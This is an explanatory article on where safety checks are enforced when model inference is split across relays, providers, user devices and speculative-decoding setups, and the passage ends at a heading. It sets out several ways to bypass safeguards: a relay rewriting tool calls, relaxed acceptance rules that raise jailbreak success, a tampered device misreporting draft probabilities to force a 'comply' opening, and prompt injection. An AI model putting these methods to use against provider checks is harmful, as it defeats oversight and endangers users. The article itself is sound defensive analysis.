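# Where safety checks should sit when model inference is split across trust boundaries

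## How one request passes through machines that different parties control

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. Inference means running a trained network. When one company owns every machine involved, it can place its safety checks wherever it likes. Much inference now runs on machines with different owners. A phone may compute the first part of an answer, a reseller may carry the request, a rented server may hold the model, and the answer may start commands on another machine. A trust boundary is a point where data or computation passes from one party's control to another's.

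A safety check is any mechanism that can block or change a model's input, output or action on safety grounds. This includes both filters that scan prompts and refusals that a developer trains into the model. Every check has an enforcement point, the place in the path where its decision takes effect. Even a correct decision can fail to protect anyone if a later machine alters what the check approved or an earlier one hid what the check needed to read. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts the parties to an agent system into six classes: developers, operators, users, other agents, component suppliers, and the environment the agent reads from. Chu argues that any defence that assumes all six are honest is unsound.

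### From the laptop to the relay

A developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" into a coding agent, where auth.ts is a file of login code. Anthropic uses this request in its documentation to show how its own agent, Claude Code, works. The session takes four turns, each one pass through the model. On the first turn, the model requests to run the project's tests with `npm test` and gets back three failures. On the second, it requests to read auth.ts and the test file. On the third, it requests an edit to auth.ts and another run of the tests, which all pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in plain text.

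The model outputs tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command or use an outside service. A program on the laptop, called the harness, carries out these requests and returns the results to the model. So `npm test` starts as text on a provider's server and passes through everything in between before it runs on the developer's machine.

The developer, or the developer's employer, controls the laptop. The harness has wide reach there. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that Claude Code can help with anything a person can do from the command line. The harness also writes most of the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the harness supplies the instructions, the list of tools and the conversation so far. The provider's server writes the system message, which has the highest priority, and sets the order of the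 opening items. Codex's source code is public, and one of its settings specifies the address that receives the requests. Whoever controls the laptop can therefore change nearly everything the model will read and send it to any server that follows the same protocol.

That address often belongs to a relay rather than to the model's provider. Such a relay, usually called an API router, receives requests for a model, forwards them and returns the answers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists reasons developers adopt one, including managing keys, switching between models, saving money and having a fallback when a provider fails. Anthropic's *LLM gateway configuration* also lists spending limits and a log of all interactions. The relay may belong to the employer or to an outside company.

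*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes what happens inside the relay. The laptop's encrypted connection ends there. The relay checks the credential it issued to the developer, picks one of its own accounts with the provider, and forwards the request under that account over a separate encrypted connection. It then streams the answer back and records the usage for billing. The relay therefore has the whole exchange in plain text. Because an agent's context accumulates over a session, by the fourth request the relay has held the test output, both files and the proposed edit. It can alter any of these in either direction, including tool calls. The provider has authenticated the relay's account, not the developer.

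Anthropic tells operators of such gateways to forward headers and request bodies unchanged and to return errors unmodified, but a dishonest operator can ignore these instructions. In 2025 Anthropic also stated that it did not endorse, maintain or audit LiteLLM, a third-party relay that its documentation covered.

### Inside the provider's servers

The provider controls the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the system message, and any filters around the model. It can read the prompt it receives and change the answer before sending it. It cannot directly tell whether the prompt matches what the laptop sent, or what happens to the answer afterwards.

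The server first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its integer index in a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The vectors that pass between layers are called activations. If Hₖ is the table of activations after layer k, with one row for each token, then Hₖ = fₖ(Hₖ₋₁), where fₖ is the computation that layer k's weights define. After the last layer, the model turns the final row into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The server picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

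This structure matters for security because the computation can stop after any layer and resume on another machine, provided the activations are sent there. A person can't read the activations, but *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that recover the user's text from them. Token selection has a different weakness. Because this step determines the words of the answer, whoever runs it can choose them regardless of what the layers computed.

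### The tools and the way back

The tool call then returns through the relay to the laptop. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out that a shell command that a coding agent runs carries the developer's own authority. An altered response can therefore change the code repository as well as the text on the developer's screen.

Some tools run elsewhere, such as a documentation server that a developer connects to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for attaching outside tools. The server's operator reads the arguments the model sends and writes the text that comes back. That text enters the next prompt and may contain hidden instructions meant to redirect the model, an attack known as prompt injection. The harness offers limited protection. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, a confined environment for running commands, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so outside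 tools have to enforce their own guardrails.

### Two guarantees under one name

People who ask whether a model stays "aligned" along this path may mean either of two guarantees. Protection of the user means that anything that reaches the user or the user's agent is the intended model's unaltered output. Protection against misuse means that a user cannot get the model's output without the provider's checks. The developer is a potential victim in the first case but a potential attacker in the second, and a check that serves one guarantee can be useless for the other.

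Suppose the relay is dishonest and changes `npm test` into a command that also downloads and runs a hostile program. Claude Code lets a developer install a hook, which is code that runs before each tool call and can block it. A hook that permits only the exact command `npm test` would stop the altered one. But if the relay put hostile code in the edit to auth.ts and the developer's rules allowed the edit, the permitted test run could execute that code. Now suppose the relay is honest but the developer wants the agent to break into somebody else's login system. The hook can't reliably prevent this, because it sits on the developer's laptop and the developer can delete it. Anthropic also supplies a mode called "bypassPermissions", which it recommends only for isolated environments.

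A filter on the provider's servers has the opposite strengths. It can block attack code before any of it leaves those servers, and the would-be intruder can't switch it off. But it doesn't protect the honest developer with the dishonest relay, because it passes a harmless `npm test` and can't check what the relay does afterward.

Designers of computer networks faced the same split decades ago. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) distinguished encryption that an application uses to protect its own messages from encryption that a network applies to all traffic to stop a misbehaving user from leaking information. They wrote, "Neither mechanism can satisfy both requirements completely."

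### Checks in the weights and checks around them

Safety training adjusts a model's weights so that the model will most probably refuse, for example, a request for malware. This check is part of the weights, so it needs no separate program, but it does need the machine that answers to run the right weights, unaltered. If the relay sends the developer's request to a cheaper model without telling the developer, whether the request is refused depends on that model instead.

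Even the right model can lose its refusals when someone modifies it to fit a smaller machine. Huang and colleagues argue that pruning, which deletes weights that seem to contribute little, can break up the pathways that carry safety behaviour while leaving the model fluent. Further training on local data can also weaken refusals. Chu argues that even with intact weights, trained refusals are necessary but not sufficient for agents, because developers train safety on single exchanges and agents act over many steps.

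A guardrail is a classifier or rule, separate from the model's own training, that checks prompts, internal states or outputs. A guardrail that reads text does not depend on which model is running. For example, the developer's hook blocks a hostile command whether it came from the intended model, a substitute or the relay. But a text guardrail must receive the right text and be placed where it can block that text from going any further. A guardrail that reads activations also needs the model to have the right weights, because the same activation values can represent something different in another model.

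Chu's survey divides an agent system into seven parts, each with its own kind of data, such as tokens, stored memories or tool results. Chu proves that if a check reads data from only one part and an attacker places the payload entirely in another, the check's chance of detection cannot rise above the baseline, because it receives the same input with or without the attack. The proof needs little beyond the definitions, and many real attacks, including Chu's own examples, leave traces in several parts at once. But the same reasoning applies to the relay, because a filter at the provider receives the same answer whether or not the relay is going to rewrite it.

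### Three ideas from computer security

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The feared attacker was a malicious user with legitimate access. Anderson's report recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. It set three conditions:

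- The monitor must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it can make it approve anything.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the monitor, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

The report then showed that a commercial system failed all of them. On the HIS 635 computer, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program called on the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III itself could not serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several break-in exercises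 had also succeeded, so the system was not tamper-proof.

By this standard a model's trained refusals cannot be a reference monitor, since nobody can exhaustively test a network with billions of weights. The developer's hook can be small, and the harness can invoke it before every tool call, but the hook is tamper-proof only against the relay, not against the developer. Anderson also deliberately excluded the protection of communications between the user and the system, assuming that other measures already provide it. A relay that reads and rewrites plain text breaks that assumption.

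The end-to-end argument applies to communications. Saltzer and colleagues held that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. They gave the example of a network at MIT that verified a checksum, a short number computed from the data, on every hop between gateways. Programmers assumed this made transmission reliable, but the data was unprotected while in a gateway's memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it handled. Over time this corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to repair them by hand from old printed listings.

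A relay with an encrypted connection on each side has the same gap in the middle. The remedy is also similar. The provider's end creates a check, and the laptop's end verifies it. A plain checksum would catch accidental errors, but a dishonest relay could alter the answer and compute a new checksum to match, so the check must depend on a secret that the relay lacks. The argument is less helpful against misuse, because the user's end belongs to the suspected attacker and a provider gains little from a check that the attacker performs. Saltzer and colleagues called their principle a guideline and warned that identifying the ends takes care.

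The trusted computing base is all the hardware and code that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) contrasts it with the much larger remainder that can misbehave without harming security. In the paper's example, anyone can fetch a digitally signed message from an untrusted place and still be sure who sent it, so neither the storage nor the channel belongs to the trusted computing base. In the running example, the user's protection currently depends on the laptop, the relay and the provider. If the laptop could verify the provider's signature on each answer, that protection would no longer depend on the relay.

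An untrusted component could still lose or delay answers. Lampson and colleagues allowed for this by asking that a system be "fail-secure", meaning that when an untrusted component fails, the system may deny access it should have granted but must not grant access it should have denied. A check "fails closed" if it refuses whenever it cannot finish its work.

Hardware can also limit what a relay's owner can do. An enclave is a region of a processor, or a virtual machine, whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code loaded into it. The hardware can sign that fingerprint with a key tied to the chip, producing a statement called an attestation. The developer's harness could demand an attestation from the relay, compare the fingerprint with that of a published program, and send nothing unless they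 match. An attestation proves which code is running, but it doesn't prove that the code is trustworthy. A relay program that copied every prompt to a public log would still produce a valid attestation. Somebody still has to read the program, which is easier if it is small, and the chip and its manufacturer become part of the trusted computing base.

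## Speculative decoding: a small model proposes and a large model checks

A large model normally makes one full pass through its layers for every token it writes. Speculative decoding cuts the number of passes. A small "draft model" writes a few tokens ahead, and the large "target model" checks them all in a single pass. Google uses the method for AI Overviews in its search engine (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*), and common serving programs such as vLLM have it built in.

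Small models often refuse less reliably than large ones, and this weakness might carry over into the answer. Zhang and colleagues tried 200 jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, on two Qwen3 models. The model with 8 billion weights resisted 89.5% of them, while its draft model, with 0.6 billion weights, resisted 19.5%. The rule for accepting proposed tokens determines whether the user gets the large model's refusals or the small model's compliance, so this rule is an enforcement point for the large model's safety training.

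### The exact rule

Let q(x) be the probability that the target model gives to token x at some position, and p(x) the probability that the draft model gives to it. One round goes as follows:

1. The draft model samples k tokens one after another, each from its own distribution p given the text so far.
2. The target model reads all k tokens in one pass and computes q at each of their positions and at the next one.
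3. Working from left to right, the server accepts each proposed token x with probability min(1, q(x)/p(x)).
4. At the first rejection, the server throws away the remaining proposals, because they continue a text that no longer exists. It draws a replacement with probability proportional to (q(x) − p(x))₊, which means q(x) − p(x) where that is positive and zero elsewhere.
5. If the server accepts all k tokens, it draws one more from q.

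A round therefore produces between 1 and k + 1 tokens, with exactly the distribution that the target model would have produced alone. A token x can enter the text in two ways. The first is that the draft model proposes x and the server accepts it, which has probability p(x) · min(1, q(x)/p(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)). The second is that the server rejects a proposal and draws x as the replacement. The total probability of a rejection is 1 minus the sum of min(p, q) over all tokens, which equals the sum of (q − p)₊ because p and q each sum to 1. The server divides by this same sum to normalize (q − p)₊, so the two cancel and the second route contributes (q(x) − p(x))₊. Adding the routes gives min(p(x), q(x)) + (q(x) − p(x))₊ = q(x).

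Suppose an answer to a harmful request can start with only two tokens, "refuse" and "comply". The target model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the draft model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The server always accepts a proposed "refuse", because q/p = 0.9/0.2 is above 1. It accepts a proposed "comply" with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. After a rejection, the replacement is always "refuse", because it is the only token for which q exceeds p. The user therefore sees "comply" with probability 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1, as with the target model alone, although the draft model proposes it 80% of the time. Generation is slower because the server accepts only 30% of the proposals.

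### The relaxed rules

Rejections slow generation, which tempts operators to accept more of the draft model's tokens. The simplest relaxed rule adds a constant ε to the ratio of the large model's probability q(x) to the draft model's probability p(x), and accepts with probability min(1, q(x)/p(x) + ε). With ε = 0.2, the server accepts a proposed "comply" with probability 0.325. The draft model proposes "comply" 80% of the time, so it comes out 0.8 × 0.325 = 26% of the time, compared with 10% under the large model alone. The extra 16 points are ε times the draft model's probability for the token. The increase is therefore largest on requests where the draft model is most likely to comply, which for a poorly aligned draft model include harmful ones.

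Other relaxed rules also let through some tokens that the target model would not have chosen. One accepts the target model's second choice when it scores nearly as high as the first. Another accepts the proposed token when the draft and target models' distributions are similar enough at that position. Their designers judged them mostly by speed and by scores on ordinary tasks.

### A hostile draft model under strict checking

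*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a draft model can influence safety when the server checks strictly. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. At zero, the model always takes its most probable token, so q is 1 for that token and 0 for all others, and the exact rule becomes a test of equality. In theory the draft model then has no influence, but bugs or shortcuts in the serving program might give it some.

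The main experiment used three pairs of small models from the Llama and Qwen families, running in vLLM. Kadadekar ran 953 prompts through them, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, social bias, truthfulness and general knowledge, and compared the target model alone with the same model paired with a draft model. The core runs produced 16,783 samples. Another 44,066 samples came from runs that varied the draft model, its numerical precision, the random seed and the number format of the computation.

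In one variation, Kadadekar trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights to prefer harmful answers, using Anthropic's public data on which of two answers people preferred, with the labels flipped. On its own, this model refused 2% of harmful requests in a held-out test, compared with 93% before this training. Kadadekar then used it as the draft model for an unmodified Llama model with 3 billion weights. All 4,006 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those the larger model gave with the ordinary draft model.

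Matching the outputs produced with the ordinary draft model differs slightly from matching those of the target model alone. In the comparison with the target model alone, 90.66% of 2,859 outputs matched. Kadadekar attributes the mismatches to rounding, since computing several positions at once adds numbers in a different order. Of the 267 outputs that differed, 10 changed classification between safe and unsafe.

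Kadadekar compared rates using Cohen's h, which measures the distance between two proportions. Values under 0.2 conventionally count as trivial. Among 17 comparisons of refusal rates on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the largest h was 0.024. It came from a run that changed the number format, where refusals went from 79% to 78%, so the draft model was not the cause. The same format change gave an h of 0.054 on a jailbreak test.

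Kadadekar presents the result as a check that a known theorem holds in real software. It is persuasive for that purpose but weaker as a general measure of safety. The experiments cover one version of one serving program, two model families and single exchanges. They don't test temperatures above zero, where Kadadekar expects the concern to be greatest. A single comparison could not reliably detect a change smaller than about 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points. The Qwen models refused 97% or 98% of the AdvBench requests, which left little room for a difference to show. A larger run with a target model of 70 billion weights had no matching run without a draft model, so it can't establish equivalence. The byte-for-byte result doesn't have these statistical problems and provides most of the support for the paper's conclusion.

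### What relaxed checking costs

Zhang and colleagues measured six relaxed rules. Their attacker is either an ordinary user who can only send prompts or an outsider who uses prompt injection. The weakness comes from the operator's choice of rule, not from tampering with either model.

To compare tasks with different scales, they calculated how much of the target model's advantage over the draft model survives:

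retention = (score with speculative decoding − draft model's score) / (target model's score − draft model's score)

A value of 1 matches the target model and 0 matches the draft model. The security scores are the shares of jailbreaks and of prompt injections that fail. The utility scores come from programming problems (HumanEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The averages below cover all six rules at settings from cautious to aggressive.

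| Models (draft/target) | Security retention | Utility retention | Speed-up on security tests | Speed-up on utility tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B/8B | 0.744 | 0.905 | 1.49× | 1.79× |
| Llama 3 1B/8B | 0.719 | 0.866 | 1.69× | 1.85× |

Retention can obscure the size of a change, so it helps to convert it back into rates. For the Qwen pair, average retention on jailbreaks was 0.782, which corresponds to about 74% of jailbreaks failing, against 89.5% for the target model alone. The share that succeed therefore rises from 10.5% to about 26%, while accuracy in mathematics falls only from 93% to about 90%. An operator who tuned the rule on mathematics problems would see little reason to stop loosening it. Zhang and colleagues found that security often started to fall once the server accepted about 30% of the proposals, while for several rules utility held up until about 70%.

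The exact-rule baseline shows how noisy these figures are. It should retain 1.0 everywhere, but it scored between 0.909 and 1.019. The lowest score, for the Llama pair on jailbreaks, is a drop of about 7 percentage points. Rounding in batched computation and inconsistency in the model that judged the answers are plausible causes. Relative to this baseline, the relaxed rules still lost about 0.23 of retention on security for both pairs and only 0.07 to 0.09 on utility, so noise doesn't explain the larger loss on security.

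Zhang and colleagues' explanation concerns the first few tokens. They prove that the change in a task's average score is at most the sum, over all positions, of the product of two factors: how far the rule shifts the distribution at that position, and how much the final score can depend on which token appears there. In mathematics and programming, an error can do damage anywhere, so the second factor is spread fairly evenly over the answer. Under attack, both factors are concentrated at the start, and the rest of the answer tends to follow from whether it opens with a refusal or an agreement.

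This suggests fixing the problem, with little loss of speed, by using the exact rule for the first L tokens and the relaxed one afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call this method SecureSD. For the Qwen pair, correcting only the first token raised average jailbreak retention from 0.782 to 1.052. For the Llama pair, correcting one token raised it only from 0.682 to 0.724, but correcting four raised it by 0.321 from the original figure and reduced the speed-up by only 0.008. Utility scores hardly changed, and the gains persisted at a temperature of 1.0.

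Retention improved less on AgentDojo, a prompt injection test in which an agent meets hostile instructions while using tools. Correcting one token raised average retention from 0.696 to 0.808. The underlying scores are low, 0.264 for the target model and 0.078 for the draft model, so small changes in them move the ratio a great deal. But an agent that follows planted instructions can go wrong far into a long task, and a correction at the beginning is a less obvious remedy for that.

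An attacker who knows about the repair could try to delay the harmful part. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 injections that first made the model repeat the original question, and they corrected the first 12 tokens. For the Qwen pair, the share of attacks that failed rose from 41.5% to 60.5%, close to the 62.5% for the target model alone. They explain that when the response starts in line with the target model, the two models disagree more later, so the server accepts fewer of the draft model's tokens even under the relaxed rule. The result is encouraging but covers only one kind of delayed attack, and no such argument is needed under the exact rule.

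The two studies' results are consistent because the studies tested different acceptance rules. Both worked mainly at temperature zero, so temperature doesn't explain the difference. Kadadekar also tried typical acceptance, a nominally looser rule, but at temperature zero it becomes nearly the same equality test as the exact rule. The rules Zhang and colleagues tested stay looser. Under the additive rule, for instance, a token to which the target model gives zero probability still passes with probability ε. Even a hostile draft model is harmless under an equality test, but an ordinary, weaker one does damage when the server accepts tokens that the target model would have rejected.

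### A draft model as a safeguard

Even the exact rule only reproduces the target model's behavior, including its failures. A jailbreak that works on the target model works equally well when a draft model is added. *SafeSpec* (2026) likewise notes that speculative inference "provides no intrinsic safety guarantees". In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) therefore deliberately gave up exactness and used the draft model to make the target model safer.

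Wang and colleagues start from a known weakness of safety training. Many models refuse mainly through their first few words, so if an attacker starts the answer with "Sure", a technique called prefilling, the model often carries on. They trained a small model, TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights), to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening. This takes much less compute than retraining the large model.

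During decoding, the method gives each candidate token the score q(x) + α(p(x) − q(x)), where α sets the draft model's influence. It also tracks the match ratio, the share of recent tokens that the draft model proposed and the combined distribution accepted. The models mostly agree on harmless requests, so the method treats a drop in the ratio as a sign of a jailbreak. It then raises α (from 0.3 to 0.8 for the Llama 2 models) and considers the top candidates of either model instead of mainly those that both rank highly.

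Suppose that, after a harmful opening, the target model would comply with probability 0.9 and the draft model with probability 0.05. At α = 0.3, the score for complying is 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.645, so the model complies. At α = 0.8, the score is 0.22, so the model refuses.

In the tests, answers started with 10, 20 or 40 harmful tokens. With 10, the attack succeeded against Llama 2 7B in 33.0% of cases without the defence and 3.6% with it. Against Vicuna, an older and less guarded model, it succeeded in 68.2% and 10.9%. The defence was somewhat weaker with 40 tokens, when the attack succeeded in 9.7% of cases against Llama 2 7B and 14.6% against Vicuna. The defence also cut the time per token by 8% to 29%. Wrong refusals of harmless but sensitive questions rose only from 20.0% to 20.8% on Llama 2 7B, though the 13B model's mathematics score dropped from 32.3% to 26.5%. Wang and colleagues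 tested no target model larger than 13 billion weights. Kadadekar calculated Cohen's h for their results and got values between 0.53 and 1.30, which also shows that the measure responds when speculative decoding changes safety.

The method makes the draft model part of the trusted computing base, so the provider has to run both models itself. The draft model's probabilities directly affect the output, whereas under the exact rule a hostile draft model is harmless if the server knows its true probabilities. If somebody replaced the draft model with one that always complies, the chance of complying would rise from the target model's 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82.

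### Drafting on the user's device

Several recent systems move the draft model to a phone or a nearby gateway so that the provider's expensive processors do less work. This puts the trust boundary between the model that proposes tokens and the model that checks them. In *HYCo*, Bae, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran the draft model on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, which connected over a commercial mobile network to the target model on a cloud server.

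The proof that speculative decoding is exact assumes that the draft model sampled each token from the distribution p that the server uses in its formula. *LoopSpec* (2026) presents it as a strength that the output is exact for any valid proposal distribution, where "valid" means that this assumption holds. It holds automatically when one operator runs both models. When a device sends p to the server, the server has only the device's report to rely on.

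The formula implies that a tampered device could force the server to accept a token of its choice, though this is a derivation, not a reported attack. In the example, suppose the device always proposes "comply" and reports that its probability was 0.05. The server computes q/p = 0.1/0.05 = 2 and accepts every time, so "comply" comes out 100% of the time instead of 10%. This works for any token with a nonzero probability under the target model, because the device can always report a probability lower than the target model's. Uploading the whole distribution instead of one number doesn't help. The device can invent a distribution with 0.05 on "comply" and 0.95 on "refuse", and the server has no evidence that the proposal wasn't a low-probability draw from it.

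A user who forced every token would merely be dictating text to the server, so the benefit comes from forcing the first ten tokens or so and then letting the large model continue by itself. This is prefilling, and the results of Wang and colleagues indicate how effective it is against models that refuse mainly through their first words. If a provider already lets users write the start of an answer, false probabilities add little. If it doesn't, they let users do so anyway. This mainly weakens protection against misuse, but when the draft model runs on a third party's gateway, it also puts protection of the user at risk.

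One possible fix is for the server to run the draft model itself on the proposed tokens, which takes a single pass of a small model. This gives the server the true p, but doesn't show whether the device sampled the token or picked it deliberately. In the example, a device that always proposed "comply" would succeed 12.5% of the time, hardly more than it should. But if the draft model's true probability for a token is lower than the target model's, picking that token deliberately succeeds every time. To rule this out, the server would also have to prescribe the random numbers and repeat the draw, much like the replay checks that can expose a host running the wrong model.

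Two other repairs do not use p. The server can decode greedily, accepting a proposal only if it is the target model's most probable token, but the provider then gives up random sampling. Kadadekar's experiment with the hostile draft model is direct evidence for this case. Alternatively, the server can draw its own token from q at each position and accept the proposal only if it matches, so the text always contains the server's draw. This keeps sampling and is exact without any assumption about the device, provided the server's random numbers are independent of the proposals.

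Matching accepts fewer tokens than the ordinary exact rule. The probability of a match is the sum of p(x)q(x) over all tokens. In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, compared with 30% under the ordinary rule. The table compares the rules in the example for a single proposal per position. Its last row shows a looser rule that Bae and colleagues use by default.

| Rule on the server | Does the server need p? | Proposals accepted (honest device) | "Comply" (honest device) | "Comply" (tampered device) |
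|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, min(1, q/p) | Yes | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Relaxed, min(1, q/p + 0.2) | Yes | 46% | 26% | 100% |
| Match with the server's own draw | No | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| Greedy | No | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Accept if q is at least 0.005 | No | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Matching is practical, and Bae and colleagues offer it as their exact mode. They recover some of the lost acceptance by letting the phone send a tree of up to 32 proposed tokens, with alternatives at some positions. If the tree in the example contained both "refuse" and "comply", one of them would always match. In this mode, the system used 27.7% less server processor time per token on a general benchmark than a server that did its own drafting with exact checks, and 11.9% less on summaries of long texts.

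By default, however, their system accepts any proposed token to which the target model gives a probability of at least 0.005, which raises the savings to 38.6% and 29.2%. The extra savings don't justify the risk if the device has been tampered with, because it can get a harmful opening accepted without lying about any probability, as long as every token meets that low threshold. The server first removes the least likely tokens, though, which limits the device's choice somewhat. Bae and colleagues found that answer quality differed from that of the server-only system by an average of 0.2 points out of 100, with a margin of about one point either way. They did not measure safety, and the results of Zhang and colleagues are a reason not to infer it from quality.

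A device that can't change the output can still waste the server's time by sending proposals that never match. Ordinary users may be able to do this too, through their prompts. *Mistletoe* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes short additions to a prompt that make the target model reject most proposals while leaving its answer largely unchanged. A provider can limit the waste by turning off speculation for sessions in which few proposals pass.

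The server should store its draw for each position and repeat it whenever a device claims to have lost the reply. If the server made a fresh draw each time, the device could resend the same position until "comply" came up, which would take ten attempts on average.

### When the device also computes the correction

The remaining step is drawing a replacement token after a rejection. The draw depends on both q and p, which sit on different machines, so one side has to send its distribution to the other. *Distributed LLM Inference via Communication-Efficient Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In the older one, the device uploads its full distribution for every proposed token, and the server draws the replacement. In the newer one, which *DSSD* (2025) introduced, the device uploads only each token and its probability. After a rejection, the server sends the target model's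 distribution to the device, which draws the replacement.

The reason for the change is bandwidth. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AsymSpec*, calculate that with the 151,936-token vocabulary of Qwen3, uploading the distributions for just four positions takes about 1.16 mebibytes, while the server's verdict takes 64 bytes. Mobile connections are usually slower in the upward direction. Their own design therefore leaves the correction to the device, in their case a gateway at the edge of the network, and it tries three methods in turn:

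- The cloud sends the K most probable tokens with their values of q. The gateway computes (q − p)₊ for these and works out an upper limit on the error from ignoring all the others. If the limit fits the error budget for the request, the gateway draws the replacement. If not, it asks for a larger K.
- The cloud draws a token y from q and sends it with q(y). The gateway accepts it with probability 1 − p(y)/q(y), or never if p(y) is larger, and otherwise asks for another. A token that passes this test follows the exact replacement distribution.
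- After a limited number of failures, the cloud sends the entire distribution.

If the gateway is honest, the error budget limits the total variation distance between the exact and the approximate answers, which is the largest difference in probability that any event can have under the two. A budget of 0.01 therefore means that the probability of harmful answers can rise by at most one percentage point. None of the six relaxed rules has a guarantee of this kind. This method's measured error was also small, at 0.0116 per correction with K = 16 for one pair of models.

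In all three methods, however, a tampered gateway makes the final choice of token. It can force a rejection by proposing a token that has almost no probability under the target model and reporting a high p for it. In the first and third methods, it then chooses the replacement itself. In the second, it rejects the cloud's tokens until a suitable one arrives or the third method begins. *Multi-Access Speculative Inference* (2026) describes a similar exchange, in which the device sends its correction token to the server and both sides add it to their copies of the text. Unless the server performs a further check, the device could insert even a token with zero probability under q, which it could not do by falsifying acceptance probabilities alone. In *X-CoSD* (2026), the server generates the candidate replacements and the device decides which to accept, so a tampered device can again reject candidates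 until a suitable one arrives.

In Yang and colleagues' protocol, each message carries identifiers that tie it to one request, position and configuration, and the two sides reuse stored random outcomes when they resend a message. These protections catch late and duplicated messages, but they don't show that the gateway followed the formula. The protocol also relies on each side reproducing its own distribution exactly.

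A server could refuse replacements with zero probability under q, but the gateway could still choose freely among the rest. Matching removes this problem because when the server's own draw differs from the proposal, that draw is already the correct next token. It also saves bandwidth, since the device sends and receives token numbers and the check doesn't require either distribution to cross the boundary.

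## A model whose layers are split between a user's device and a server

In split inference, the phone runs the first layers of the large model and sends the resulting activations to a server, which computes the rest. The phone can then use a model too large for its memory, and the provider keeps most of the weights to itself. Many designers also present the split as a privacy measure because the prompt's words never leave the phone, whereas a phone that only drafts tokens still sends the server text it can read.

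### Who writes the answer

The simplest design splits the model at one point. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) studies a version in which the server runs every layer after the split and picks each token of the answer. The server never receives the prompt, but it can read the answer. Each new token has to pass through the device's layers before the server can compute the next one, so a tampered device could send activations for a token other than the one the server picked.

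Other designs have two cuts. The device runs the first and last layers, including the step that turns vectors into words, and the server runs only the middle of the model. *RAC* (2026) describes one set of activations going up to the server after the first cut and another coming back after the second. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, built such a system with the 32-layer Mistral 7B. A local graphics card ran the first two layers and the last two, and a rented server ran the 28 in between. The server neither received nor produced text, and about 8 kilobytes per token crossed the network in each direction. Each token took about 120 milliseconds, nearly two thirds of it network delay.

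*Joint Partitioning and Placement of Foundation Models for Real-Time Edge AI* (Djuhera, Koch and Binotto, 2025) proposes moving the cuts during operation when a connection slows down or a machine is overloaded. In this scheme, a rule keeps the privacy-critical segments, typically the first and last, on trusted machines.

### A design with a device-controlled cache

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models*, describe a design that falls between these two. The user's device looks up the prompt's vectors and sends them to the cloud, which runs the model's main layers. The device also decides how much of the conversation the cloud may use. A server normally keeps a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that they can be used in processing later ones. With each request, the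 device sends a flag that permits or forbids use of this cache and a number that limits how many entries the cloud may use. The cloud keeps the entries either way, so these controls work only if the cloud obeys them.

The device's control over the cache also matters for misuse. If the cache holds the provider's system message, a device that forbids use of the cache removes that message from the computation. A provider that relies on the message for safety would have to exempt it from the device's control.

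Li and colleagues split the last step as well. A model turns its final vector h into a score for every token by multiplying it by a matrix W and adding constants b. They cut the vector and the matrix in two:

z = h_device · W_device + h_cloud · W_cloud + b

The device handles 96 of the vector's 4,096 numbers and the cloud handles the other 4,000. The device adds the two sets of scores, rules out tokens that don't belong to the chosen language, and draws the next token.

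This hides less from the cloud than it appears to. The cloud computes all 4,096 numbers, so it lacks only the device's 2.3% of the matrix. The device also sends every token it draws back to the cloud, along with a few drafted tokens for checking. Li and colleagues list these tokens among what the cloud can observe. The cloud can therefore read the answer even though the device makes the final choice of words.

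With a consumer graphics card on the device, the system took 96 milliseconds per token, compared with 178 for a plain split. It produced the same next token as the full cloud model 98.6% of the time. Li and colleagues did not measure refusals. They listed what the cloud can observe but did not test how much of the prompt it could reconstruct.

### What the provider's checks lose

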